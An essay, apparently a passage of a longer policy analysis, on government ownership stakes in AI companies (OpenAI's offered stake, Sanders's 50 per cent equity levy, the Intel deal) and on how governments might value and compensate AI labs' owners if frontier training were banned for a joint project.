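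Sanders (2026), in *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, told the Senate that Anthropic had suggested "national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in A.I." But Anthropic was "sitting it out" when Trump raised the idea in June, according to Tech Times. Google and Meta don't appear to have answered in public, and in July Avcioglu reported that nobody knew whether they would agree. They had little reason to volunteer, because if OpenAI's gift improved Washington's attitude to the whole industry, its rivals would benefit without giving up a share.

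There has been no sign of a deal since. In August OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants for 14 research projects but did not mention a government stake. In late November *Mint* still described the 5 per cent stake as something Altman had discussed in July. By then Anthropic had sold shares to the public, and a listed company's directors would find it harder to justify giving 5 per cent away.

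### Intel, 2025: a stake for money already promised

Trump had a recent deal with the chipmaker Intel to copy. In August 2025, days after calling for the resignation of Intel's head, Lip-Bu Tan, he suggested that the company give the government a 10 per cent stake. Tan agreed, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The government committed $8.9 billion for the shares. Of this, $5.7 billion came from grants that Intel had been awarded but not yet paid under the CHIPS Act, a law subsidising American chip factories. The rest came from the Secure Enclave programme, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026).

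Intel therefore gave up shares partly to receive money it had expected to get without giving up any. This is a mild form of the commitment problem, because a new administration added a condition to its predecessor's promise. According to Avcioglu, Trump said in May 2026 that he should have asked for a larger stake in Intel. An AI company that donated 5 per cent would have no guarantee against a later president asking for another 5 per cent.

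Canada took a more conventional approach in November 2026 and agreed to invest in Cohere, a Canadian AI developer. Bloomberg's *Canada’s Sovereign Wealth Fund to Start Its Retail Offering in 2027* (2026) reported that the investment was worth up to C$1.6 billion and that Cohere was valued at more than $20 billion. If that valuation is in US dollars, the investment would buy a stake of at most 6 per cent, about the size of the one Altman offered Washington for free.

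### Sanders's 50 per cent levy

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, wants ten times Altman's figure. He set out the terms in the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which he introduced on 18 June. Any company with more than $200 million of yearly AI sales would pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares, leaving the Treasury with half of the company. To give the state a fraction g of a company with N existing shares, the company has to issue

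new shares = N × g / (1 − g)

A company with N existing shares would issue N/19 new shares for a 5 per cent stake and N for a 50 per cent stake. It would receive nothing for the new shares, and a 50 per cent stake would halve every existing owner's percentage. The company would also have to issue the new shares in the same mix of classes as the existing ones, so founders could not keep control by holding shares with extra votes.

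The company would owe the tax again on any shares it issued later, including those it gave to employees. If it sold new shares to investors, it would have to give the fund the same number. For each $100 billion it raised, its private owners would lose about $50 billion to the fund. AI developers often need new capital, and this rule would push them towards borrowing.

Large companies would have 90 days to separate their AI and non-AI businesses, and the government would take half of the AI business only, according to Leddy in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. Google would keep all of its search business if officials could separate it from AI, which may not be possible. A company could not avoid giving up the stake by moving abroad if its managers stayed in America or most of its shareholders remained the same, according to the bill's summary,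 also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*.

A seven-member commission would vote the shares and choose as many directors as the shares allowed. The president would appoint its members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders. The directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety and several other goals, even at the expense of the other shareholders. Sanders told the Senate that the government would have equal representation on each board and could block harmful decisions.

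Sen. Bernie Sanders also wants Americans to have "the ability to slow it down", according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. But the bill forbids the commission to use its votes in ways that coordinate the conduct of competing companies. The commission could slow one laboratory down, but that would let the others take the lead, and making several pause together might break the rule.

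Sanders's office estimated that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year by distributing 5 per cent of its value. At the same rate, Altman's $800 billion would pay each person about $115 a year. The table compares the stakes.

| Stake | Share of company | Value | What the state pays | Outcome by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 9.9% | $8.9bn | $8.9bn, mostly in unpaid grants | Agreed in August 2025 |
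| Cohere (Canada) | at most 6% | up to C$1.6bn | up to C$1.6bn | Announced |
| OpenAI's reported offer | up to 5% | $42.6bn | Nothing | No known deal |
| Sanders's levy | 50% | $7tn for all companies | Nothing | In committee |

The bill was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). BillTrack50 (2026), a legislation tracker, listed Sanders as the only sponsor and the bill's referral to the Senate Finance Committee on 18 June as the last action. Democrats won control of Congress in November, but bills lapse when a Congress ends. Sanders would have to reintroduce it in 2027, and Trump could veto it.

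### What OpenAI seemed to want

Altman's stated reason was that a public stake is the best way to share the benefits of AI. TAG24's *OpenAI considers US government ownership stake in bid to improve ties* reported another reason, that OpenAI hoped to improve its relations with the administration. Neither the company nor the government has confirmed this, but the timing supports it. In June Anthropic had switched off access to its most advanced models to comply with an export control order. The White House had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few approved partners. In July Altman told Fortune that he accepted government testing if the process was "understandable, fair and quick".

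OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public while investors were growing doubtful about the cost of data centres, so it had good reason to reduce political risk first. In a Financial Times article, Altman also called for an American-led international forum to set standards for AI. He may have expected a company partly owned by the government to have more influence over those standards, though he didn't say so. The reports do not mention any concession that OpenAI demanded in return for its shares.

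Giving the government 5 per cent of a company can still leave the original owners better off if it makes strict controls less likely. Suppose a company would be worth $1,000 billion if the government left it alone and $500 billion under strict controls. If investors see a 30 per cent chance of strict controls, they will value it at $850 billion, close to OpenAI's valuation. If the gift cuts that chance to 20 per cent, the company's value rises to $900 billion. The original owners' remaining 95 per cent is then worth $855 billion, $5 billion more than they had before giving away shares now worth $45 billion.

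OpenAI was therefore offering to pay to stay in business, so its offer is little guide to how much it would want to be paid to stop. No law required it to offer the 5 per cent, but the offer was not fully voluntary, because the government was already holding up the release of new models. The reports also don't mention votes or board seats, which Sanders considered essential.

### The state as both owner and regulator

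Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the government cannot regulate AI companies neutrally if it owns part of them. Leddy quotes him pointing out that the government buys from these companies, taxes and investigates them, and can sue or subsidise them. A government that owned half of one laboratory and none of another would be tempted to favour the first. Altman's plan for equal stakes would reduce this danger among the big companies, but a new competitor without a government stake would still be at a disadvantage. The telephone companies on COMSAT's board had a similar conflict of interest.

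Some of this conflict already exists. At least 105 members of Congress have disclosed household investments in AI companies or their suppliers, worth a total of $75 million to $287 million, according to Common Dreams' *Amid Urgent Demand for Oversight, Analysis Details 105 US Lawmakers Personally Invested*. Trump personally owns Nvidia shares, and in November he said he would have "loved" the government to own some too. The government also decides which chips Nvidia may export.

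A second objection is that a government with a large stake has more reason to rescue a failing company. In October, House progressives drafted a resolution against bailouts for AI companies and their lenders, as Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'* reported. Sanders's bill forbids using the fund's money for a rescue, but Congress could still pay for one from ordinary taxes. His office claims that the companies would bear the losses if their value fell. The public would have paid nothing for the shares, so it would have no purchase money to lose, but families relying on $1,000 a year would also lose if share prices halved.

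### Would public stakes help a joint project?

The state would also lose money on its own shares if it banned frontier training. In accounting terms, though, a stake it received free makes a ban cheaper. Suppose a ban cuts the value of AI companies by D and the state owns a fraction s of them. Compensating the other owners in full would cost

payment to other owners = (1 − s) × D

If D is $1,000 billion, the state would pay $950 billion if it held a 5 per cent stake and $500 billion if it held a 50 per cent stake. It would also lose $50 billion or $500 billion, respectively, on its own shares, but it had paid nothing for them.

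Politicians may care more about the loss on the state's own shares, because voters would see their dividends fall. In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and a pause in advanced AI development until a federal regulator exists. Sanders evidently supports both a ban and a public stake, but if the fund came first, the voters receiving its dividends might become the ban's strongest opponents.

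A 5 per cent stake without votes would therefore probably make a joint project slightly harder to bring about. It would save the government little on compensation and give it no control, while giving officials and voters a reason to protect share prices. A 50 per cent stake with votes would help much more. The state could stop companies from moving training abroad or spending money on a lawsuit against a training ban, though state ownership didn't secure managers' cooperation in British steel. The main difficulty would be getting the shares, because owners would fight a 50 per cent levy for the same reasons they would fight the ban.

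National stakes could also complicate talks with other governments. A fund that paid dividends only to Americans would give them a reason to oppose sharing the project's profits with eight other founding countries, and Canadians might feel the same about Cohere. Governments could instead exchange their holdings for shares in the project, but they would first have to agree on what each company was worth.

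A "golden share" would avoid some of these problems. The government took one in U.S. Steel when it approved a deal for the company in 2025, and can use it to veto some of the company's decisions, according to CBS News. A golden share in an AI laboratory could let the government veto large training runs without giving it an interest in the share price. The owners would still want compensation for whatever the veto cost them.

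## What each method would cost for today's AI firms

A government that stops a laboratory from training new models, by golden share or by statute, has to decide what to offer the laboratory's owners. Earlier governments based such offers on profits or share prices, gave owners shares in the new venture, or held auctions. For Anthropic in December 2026, an offer based on profits would be less than $40 billion, and one based on share prices would be more than $1.6 trillion.

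### The firms' finances in late 2026

| Firm | Latest value | Revenue, July to September 2026 | Profit or loss, same quarter | Status of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.63tn (3 December) | $17bn | Operating loss of $0.57bn | Market price; company's own figures, quarter unaudited |
| OpenAI | $1.25tn (November) | $10bn | Adjusted operating loss of $10.9bn | Press reports |
| xAI | None of its own | $7.6bn for SpaceX's whole AI business | Large past losses | Company's own figures, quarter unaudited |
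| Cohere | Over $20bn (November) | No public accounts | No public accounts | Press report |

Anthropic's market value comes from CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. The quarterly results come from Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*, which draws on Anthropic's disclosures and documents OpenAI gave investors. OpenAI's loss excludes $2.6 billion of staff pay in shares, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. OpenAI's valuation comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources, cited in Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026) found no written statement from the company, which had itself announced the earlier $852 billion valuation in March.

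xAI merged with SpaceX in February, in a deal that valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *SpaceX revenue jumps 161% to $14.58 billion* (2026). Investors can no longer buy xAI separately, so it has no price.

American rules require auditors to check the yearly accounts in a prospectus but not the later quarterly ones. The most reliable figures for any of these companies are therefore Anthropic's for 2023 to 2025, reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge*.

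| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.04bn | $0.55bn | $1.5bn |
| 2024 | $0.39bn | $2.98bn | $8.3bn |
| 2025 | $4.59bn | $8.06bn | $42.0bn |
| First half of 2026 (unaudited) | $16.29bn | $0.69bn | $80.7bn |

About $72.4 billion of Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss over six months was an accounting charge rather than spending. It arose because investors held notes that they could convert into shares, and the notes rose in value with the company, so the operating loss is a better guide to the business.

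Even a market value depends on which shares are counted. CNA's figure of $1.63 trillion for Anthropic implies about 13.3 billion shares. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that the seven founders own about 10 per cent, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price of $83, which implies about 18 billion shares. The larger count probably includes shares that Anthropic will issue to holders of options and similar rights. On that count the company was worth about $2.2 trillion on 3 December, and a government buying it would have to pay those holders too. The calculations below use $1.63 trillion.

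### A multiple of profit

The British coal owners received about twelve times their recent yearly profit. Anthropic has never had a year of operating profit, so a tribunal that looked only at its audited accounts would award nothing for the business. On an adjusted basis, which leaves out some costs, the company made $1.618 billion in the first half of 2026. Doubling that and applying the coal multiple gives

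2 × $1.618bn × 12 = $38.8 billion

or 2.4 per cent of the market value. OpenAI would get nothing on either basis. Nor would the interim payments that kept coal companies going be any help, because the ministry set them as a share of past profits.

Investors evidently expect much larger profits later. At twelve years' purchase, a price of $1.63 trillion corresponds to a profit of $136 billion a year, twice Anthropic's entire revenue at its third-quarter rate. A tribunal could use a forecast instead. If a company will earn a steady yearly profit of A, starting after n years without profit, and a buyer wants a return of r, the business is worth

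value = (A / r) ÷ (1 + r)^n

If profit reached $200 billion a year after four years, the value at a 10 per cent return would be $1,366 billion. A buyer who wanted 15 per cent would pay $762 billion. If profit reached only $50 billion, the value at 10 per cent would be $341 billion. Expert witnesses could defend any of these assumptions, so the award would depend mostly on which experts the arbitrators believed.

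The arbitrators would also have to decide what the company could lawfully have done without the ban. British valuers similarly had to imagine that the coal Act had never existed. According to the close reading of the prospectus in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's core plan is for AI to improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. A joint project would exist to control that activity. Counting profits from it would make taxpayers pay for the right to do something their governments considered too dangerous for a private company, but excluding them might leave little of Anthropic's value.

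### The market price

The railway method avoids forecasts, but it needs a steady price. Anthropic's shares had four very different ones in just over two weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November (offer price) | $83.00 | $1.11tn |
| 19 November (day's high) | $115.10 | $1.54tn |
| 25 November (day's low) | $73.85 | $0.99tn |
| 3 December (record) | $122.18 | $1.63tn |

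Anthropic's market value rose by about $645 billion in the eight days to 3 December, with no change in the law. In October, investors had cut their valuation from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in a week after the company disclosed some of its finances, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). Averaging prices over six days, as Labour did in 1946, would not remove swings of this size. A government would need to average them over many months, and Anthropic has not traded for that long.

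Labour also let railway owners use prices from before the 1945 election, to remove the effect of the party's plans. Anthropic has no equivalent earlier price, because its shares began trading five months after Sanders introduced his levy and a month after the press reported Altman's talk of merging the laboratories.

Rumours of a generous buyout can push the price up, too. Suppose investors see a chance q of a buyout at the current share price plus a premium m, and think the company is worth E on its own. Then

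price = q(1 + m) × price + (1 − q)E

and so

price = (1 − q)E / (1 − q(1 + m))

If investors believe the government's promise to pay the market price with no premium, the share price equals E and the promise does no harm. If they expect an even chance of a buyout at 30 per cent above the market price, the share price rises to 1.43E, and the government pays 1.86E if it buys. The government can avoid this by announcing a reference date that has already passed, as Labour did.

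A harder question is whether to pay for hopes that the ban destroys. Suppose investors see one chance in ten that Anthropic builds AGI and becomes worth $10 trillion, and otherwise expect it to be worth $700 billion. Those expectations produce exactly its December price:

0.1 × $10,000bn + 0.9 × $700bn = $1,630 billion

Almost two-thirds of the compensation would then pay for the chance of AGI. The owners would lose that chance, and those who bought shares late paid full price for it. But no law guaranteed that a private company could build AGI without government interference, and a government has a good case for paying less than the full price.

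OpenAI has no market price. Its reported value comes from a sale of about $15 billion of new shares, 1.2 per cent of the company, and OpenAI had first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion. A private company that expected a buyout at its latest valuation could arrange a small sale to friendly investors at a high price. It would be safer to have an arbitrator compare OpenAI with a listed company, as the railway rules did for unquoted securities. Anthropic's value is about 24 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. The same multiple gives OpenAI $960 billion, nearly $300 billion less than the reported figure, and its heavier losses would justify a further cut.

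### Companies that lose only part of their business

A ban on frontier training would leave Google and Meta most of their business, so a government would owe them at most for the part they lost. In principle, that is the difference between the company's value with and without the ban, but nobody can observe both. If a company worth $3 trillion fell by 5 per cent on the day the ban was announced, it would claim $150 billion, and the government would reply that other news had moved the market. Share prices can move a lot without a ban, as when Anthropic's rose by over 9 per cent in one day in December, though those of large, established companies are usually steadier.

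The loss might also be smaller than these companies claimed. Meta was trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling new shares in October, while investors worried about the cost of AI. A ban that also bound its competitors would let it spend less on AI, and it could still run its advertising business on models bought from the project. Google bought Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the public offering, and would receive part of any payment to Anthropic's owners.

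Governments could value equipment that a ban left idle as Labour valued hauliers' lorries, at replacement cost less depreciation. SpaceX spent $16.4 billion on AI in the third quarter, according to CNA's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*. A year of spending at that rate, on equipment with a five-year life, would leave assets worth about $59 billion. But SpaceX earns most of its AI revenue by renting data centres to others, including Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI. If the joint project became its tenant, the company might lose little beyond the prospects of its Grok models. SpaceX's position is closer to that of Hughes in 1964 than to that of AT&T, and it would probably be the easiest of the large developers to satisfy with contracts.

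### Free shares in the project

Shares in the joint project would cost the treasury little cash, but the project would have to earn very large profits to make them worth as much as the companies' own. Forethought's plan leaves 23 per cent of the equity for companies, individuals and latecomer countries. If the owners of Anthropic and OpenAI received that whole block, it would match their combined value of $2.88 trillion only if

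value of the project = $2.88tn / 0.23 = $12.5 trillion

An investor who wants an 8 per cent return would expect such a project to earn about $1 trillion a year. If the project were worth $3 trillion, the block would be worth $690 billion, about a quarter of what the owners had lost.

The governments would also give up the money they had hoped to raise by selling those shares, and member states would have to provide it instead. With total costs of $1 trillion, and a tenth of the shares going free to countries in good standing, the 23 per cent block would have raised about $256 billion.

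COMSAT paid no dividend for its first six years, and the governors of a joint project might care less about profit than COMSAT's managers did. Shares would appeal most to owners who expected AGI soon and trusted the governors to charge for it. Other owners could sell their shares if they were freely tradable, so the project should list them on a stock exchange from the start.

### An auction for small developers

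Small AI developers could bid in auctions like Germany's for payments to stop. Suppose ten bid, and the government caps payments at $5 billion per firm and accepts eight bids. If competition cut the average payment to two-fifths of the cap, as in the first German round, the government would pay $16 billion instead of $40 billion. The cap would fall in later rounds, and after the last round the law would require the remaining firms to stop without payment.

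Only firms that had trained models near the computing threshold before the announcement should be able to bid. Otherwise governments would pay companies that never intended to cross it, and new companies would form just to collect the money. The bids would also need a common unit, perhaps the computing power each firm gave up. Germany's price per megawatt is too low to be a guide. At its highest ceiling, SpaceX would receive about €280 million for its 1.7 gigawatts of computing capacity (the figure in Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3*), which is about what it spends on AI in two days.

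An auction wouldn't work for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, because the project needs all of them to stop. Knowing they couldn't lose, they would each ask for the maximum price, and officials would still have to value the companies to set that maximum. An American auction also couldn't bind DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that was close to raising $12 billion in October. DeepSeek would stop only if China joined the agreement.

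### A package for one laboratory

Governments can combine these methods. The invented firm from the start has a business worth $900 billion and one chance in ten of defeating the ban. Fighting the ban would cost it $10 billion, and if it lost, a court would likely award it $200 billion. Under the bargaining condition, it will accept $260 billion. The example also assumes that the ban leaves the firm no other business.

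The government offers $220 billion in government bonds. The lab receives half on signing and a quarter after one year, once inspectors confirm that it has handed over its model weights and training code. It receives the last quarter after three years if it has not resumed frontier training abroad. An independent trustee holds the unpaid bonds, which earn interest for the lab.

The lab also receives 4 per cent of the project in non-voting shares. If the project has an even chance of being worth $3 trillion and otherwise fails, these shares are worth $60 billion on average. The lab's owners dislike the risk, so they value the shares at $40 billion.

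Finally, the lab gets a contract to run data centres for $20 billion a year over five years. Most of the $100 billion total goes on wages and electricity. At a profit margin of 15 per cent, the lab earns $3 billion a year, and five years of that profit is worth $12 billion today at a discount rate of 8 per cent. The lab counts it as $10 billion because the project might cancel the contract.

In return the lab gives up its legal claims in stages. It drops half on signing and a quarter with each later payment, so if a new government blocks a payment, the lab can still sue for that part. Suppose the owners see a 10 per cent chance that the one-year payment never comes and a 20 per cent chance for the three-year payment. A quarter of the claims is worth a quarter of the likely award, or $50 billion, so the right to sue adds

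0.1 × $50bn + 0.2 × $50bn = $15 billion

| Part of the package | Cost to the government | Value to the lab's owners |
|---|---|---|
| Stock on signing | $110bn | $110bn |
| Stock after one year | $55bn | $49.5bn |
| Stock after three years | $55bn | $44bn |
| Project shares without votes | $60bn | $40bn |
| Contract | $12bn | $10bn |
| Claims kept until payment | nothing, if it pays | $15bn |
| Total | $292bn | $268.5bn |

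The owners accept, because $268.5 billion is more than $260 billion. If they had given up all their claims on signing, the package would have been worth $253.5 billion, and they would have refused. If delays and legal costs took away half the value of the claims, the total would be $261 billion, just above the $260 billion they need.

The $292 billion cost is also within the government's limit of $340 billion if the project is worth $1,500 billion to the government. If the project were worth only $600 billion, the limit would be $250 billion and the government should not make the offer. The package also would not satisfy a lab with a 30% chance of defeating the ban, which would want $400 billion.

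A single payment of $260 billion in cash would be $32 billion cheaper, but it would leave the government with no hold over the lab afterwards. For the extra money, the government gets three years in which the owners lose by hiding know-how or moving their training abroad. That seems a reasonable price if the project needs the lab's cooperation, but a waste if it only needs the lab to stop.

### Can governments afford it?

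Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, considers outright purchase implausible. Ufberg reported in June, in *What AI nationalization could really look like*, that Hammond's reasons are the high cost of the leading companies and the likelihood that the government would damage whatever it bought. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on LessWrong, calls full government takeover legally, politically and practically unlikely, and cites more than $1 trillion of private funding.

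Buying Anthropic and OpenAI at their latest valuations would cost 9 per cent of American gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. American GDP is about $32 trillion. Britain paid a similar share for its railways, which cost £927 million, or between 8 and 9 per cent of its 1947 GDP of roughly £11 billion. It bought the coal industry as well.

The comparison makes the AI purchase look more affordable than it would be, though. Railway stock paid 3 per cent, and the interest came to about a quarter of one per cent of national output. Even in their worst year between the wars, the railways had earned enough to cover it. At an illustrative 5 per cent, interest on $2.88 trillion would be $144 billion a year, or 0.45 per cent of output. Anthropic and OpenAI had combined revenue of about $108 billion a year at their third-quarter rate, before any costs.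 Taxpayers would have to pay the interest until the project made money.

Buying every leading company outright would be impossible. Hill and Menke estimate that six companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, are together worth about $16 trillion, half of annual American output.

A settlement like the invented lab's would cost much less. The government paid 32 per cent of the value of that lab's business, including just over 24 per cent in government stock. The same proportions for Anthropic and OpenAI come to about $930 billion, of which $700 billion would be stock. That stock would equal 2.2 per cent of output, and the interest on it would be $35 billion a year. A settlement at this price depends on the owners believing that they have only one chance in ten of stopping the ban. Hammond's objection on cost is therefore sound against a purchase at market price but fairly weak against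 a negotiated exit.

A state that bought all of Anthropic would also acquire its cash. The company held $131.7 billion at the end of June and raised over $107 billion in November, so it probably had about $240 billion, or 15 per cent of its December value. Few owners of collieries or railways had comparable cash holdings.

Governments might also wait for a lower price. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Nathan Sanders, 2026) proposes a takeover if investors lose faith in the firms. If Anthropic's value fell by 80 per cent, it would cost about $330 billion. But a joint project meant to control a dangerous technology can't wait for the stock market to fall. Voters might also see the purchase as the kind of rescue that House progressives want to rule out.

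Spencer Ackerman would pay the owners nothing. After readers took his call for nationalisation as support for a bailout, Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, answered that he wanted expropriation and suggested giving the owners "$20 and bus fare". Suppose a law really could reduce the invented lab's fallback payment to zero. The lab would then settle for

0.1 × $900bn − $10bn = $80 billion

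instead of $260 billion. But a threat of confiscation would give every owner a reason to fight, and would probably bring in investors in other industries who feared they might be next. If it raised the lab's chance of winning from one in ten to three in ten, the price would be back at $260 billion. The American constitution's requirement to pay for seized property also makes a fallback of zero unlikely for anything the state actually takes.

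### Money raised in expectation of a buyout

If investors expect compensation, they will build more of what the government means to ban. Suppose an investor can spend $100 billion on a data centre worth $120 billion without a ban and $20 billion with one, and the chance of a ban is 30 per cent. On average it is worth

0.7 × $120bn + 0.3 × $20bn = $90 billion

so the investor shouldn't build it. With a promise to refund the cost after a ban, the average rises to $114 billion, and the investor builds. Kaplow's general view is that investors should bear the risk of a new law as they bear other business risks, because relief from the government removes their reason to prepare for it. Here the case is stronger than for an ordinary reform. The extra money would buy more powerful models as well as idle buildings, and so increase the danger that the ban was meant to reduce.

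A cut-off date would limit this. For OpenAI, governments could start with the value the company announced in March 2026, before Sanders's bill and the reports of joint-project talks, and add only the cash it has raised since. That gives about $867 billion instead of $1,250 billion. The method is harder on recent buyers, because their shares are identical to those employees have held for years, and the government can't easily pay different prices for them. But people who bought Anthropic shares in November did so after months of public debate about taking over the company, so they can't as easily say they were surprised.

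Compensation also rewards the people who raced hardest, since the most advanced laboratory receives the largest payment. Governments could instead refund only what investors had put in. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion when it filed its prospectus. Including the November money, it had raised about $248 billion and probably still held about $240 billion. It could therefore repay investors almost entirely from its own cash, and the state would have to add very little.

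Refunding investment would be very cheap, and would deny the founders a fortune for having built something that governments then judged unsafe. It would also be unfair to late buyers, because the refund comes to about $19 a share and people who bought in the public offering paid $83. Many of those who made large gains will already have sold, leaving pension funds and small savers holding the shares. A court would probably also look to market value. The refund is more useful as the lowest figure in a negotiation than as a rule for the final price.

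### Founders, staff and suppliers

Anthropic's founders control the company through a special class F share, and Mowshowitz expects them to keep running it indefinitely. The market price of ordinary shares doesn't include the value of that control, so a government that paid the founders $150 billion for their 10 per cent would not be compensating them for losing it, and control may be what they value most.

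But not every founder will oppose a ban. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that in September Amodei urged the whole industry to slow down. Anthropic made clear in its prospectus that it would not slow down alone. A founder with those views might accept a ban that bound his competitors equally, and care more about who ran the joint project than about the price. Governments could offer him a place in the project's scientific leadership, though they would have to offer his rivals something similar.

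Employees matter to the project more than shareholders do, and keeping them would cost less. OpenAI's share-based pay was $2.6 billion in the third quarter. Matching that rate for five years would cost a joint project $52 billion, about 4 per cent of the company's reported value. The payments should depend on staying, because a researcher who has just received a large sum for old shares can afford to leave. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's employees and founders can together overrule the trust that oversees the company, so generous terms for staff could also help to win the company's agreement.

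Suppliers might end up with nothing, depending on the method. Anthropic has promised to spend nearly $900 billion on computing, according to The Korea Times, or roughly $800 billion, according to Mowshowitz. A state that bought the company's shares would inherit those promises. If it instead banned frontier training and paid the shareholders directly, the company would still owe its suppliers but have none of the compensation, and Amazon and Google would probably have to claim what they could in bankruptcy court. Paying the company itself would be safer for suppliers, because the company would have to settle with its creditors before it paid its owners. The coal companies received their compensation this way.

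The suppliers would lose much less than $900 billion, since they could rent the computers to someone else and cancel some that they had not yet built. If they recovered 70 per cent of the money, they would lose $270 billion. The joint project could reduce this further by taking over the contracts. Some suppliers also own part of their customers, so they would get some compensation as shareholders, but it would not match each supplier's losses. Seven technology companies, including Nvidia and TSMC, put $26 billion into Anthropic's private sale, and in February Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI and Nvidia committed $30 billion.

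### Which country pays

Only a government with authority over a company can ban its work, and the company would sue that government. For Anthropic and OpenAI, that government is the United States. If Germany or Japan promised a share of the compensation and then failed to pay, the United States would still owe the money.

The other members could contribute in proportion to their equity. The United States would hold 52 per cent and Forethought's other eight founding countries 15 per cent between them. Of a $704 billion bill for Anthropic and OpenAI, the United States would therefore pay about $546 billion and the other eight $158 billion. Their parliaments would have to explain why they were borrowing to pay mostly American shareholders. The United States would also recover some of its money through tax. If half the owners paid 20 per cent on what they received, it would collect about $70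 billion, while the other countries would collect tax only from their own investors, such as Japan's SoftBank. A fair division would subtract these receipts before splitting the bill.

A joint project by middle-sized powers, without the United States, would have no power to stop the American laboratories and so no reason to compensate them. It would have to spend its money on competing with them. Leicht's essay on such a project, *The Moonshot*, argues that governments would have to carry the cost because their capital markets are too shallow, and that no country could fund it alone. Leicht also expects American pressure against the attempt.
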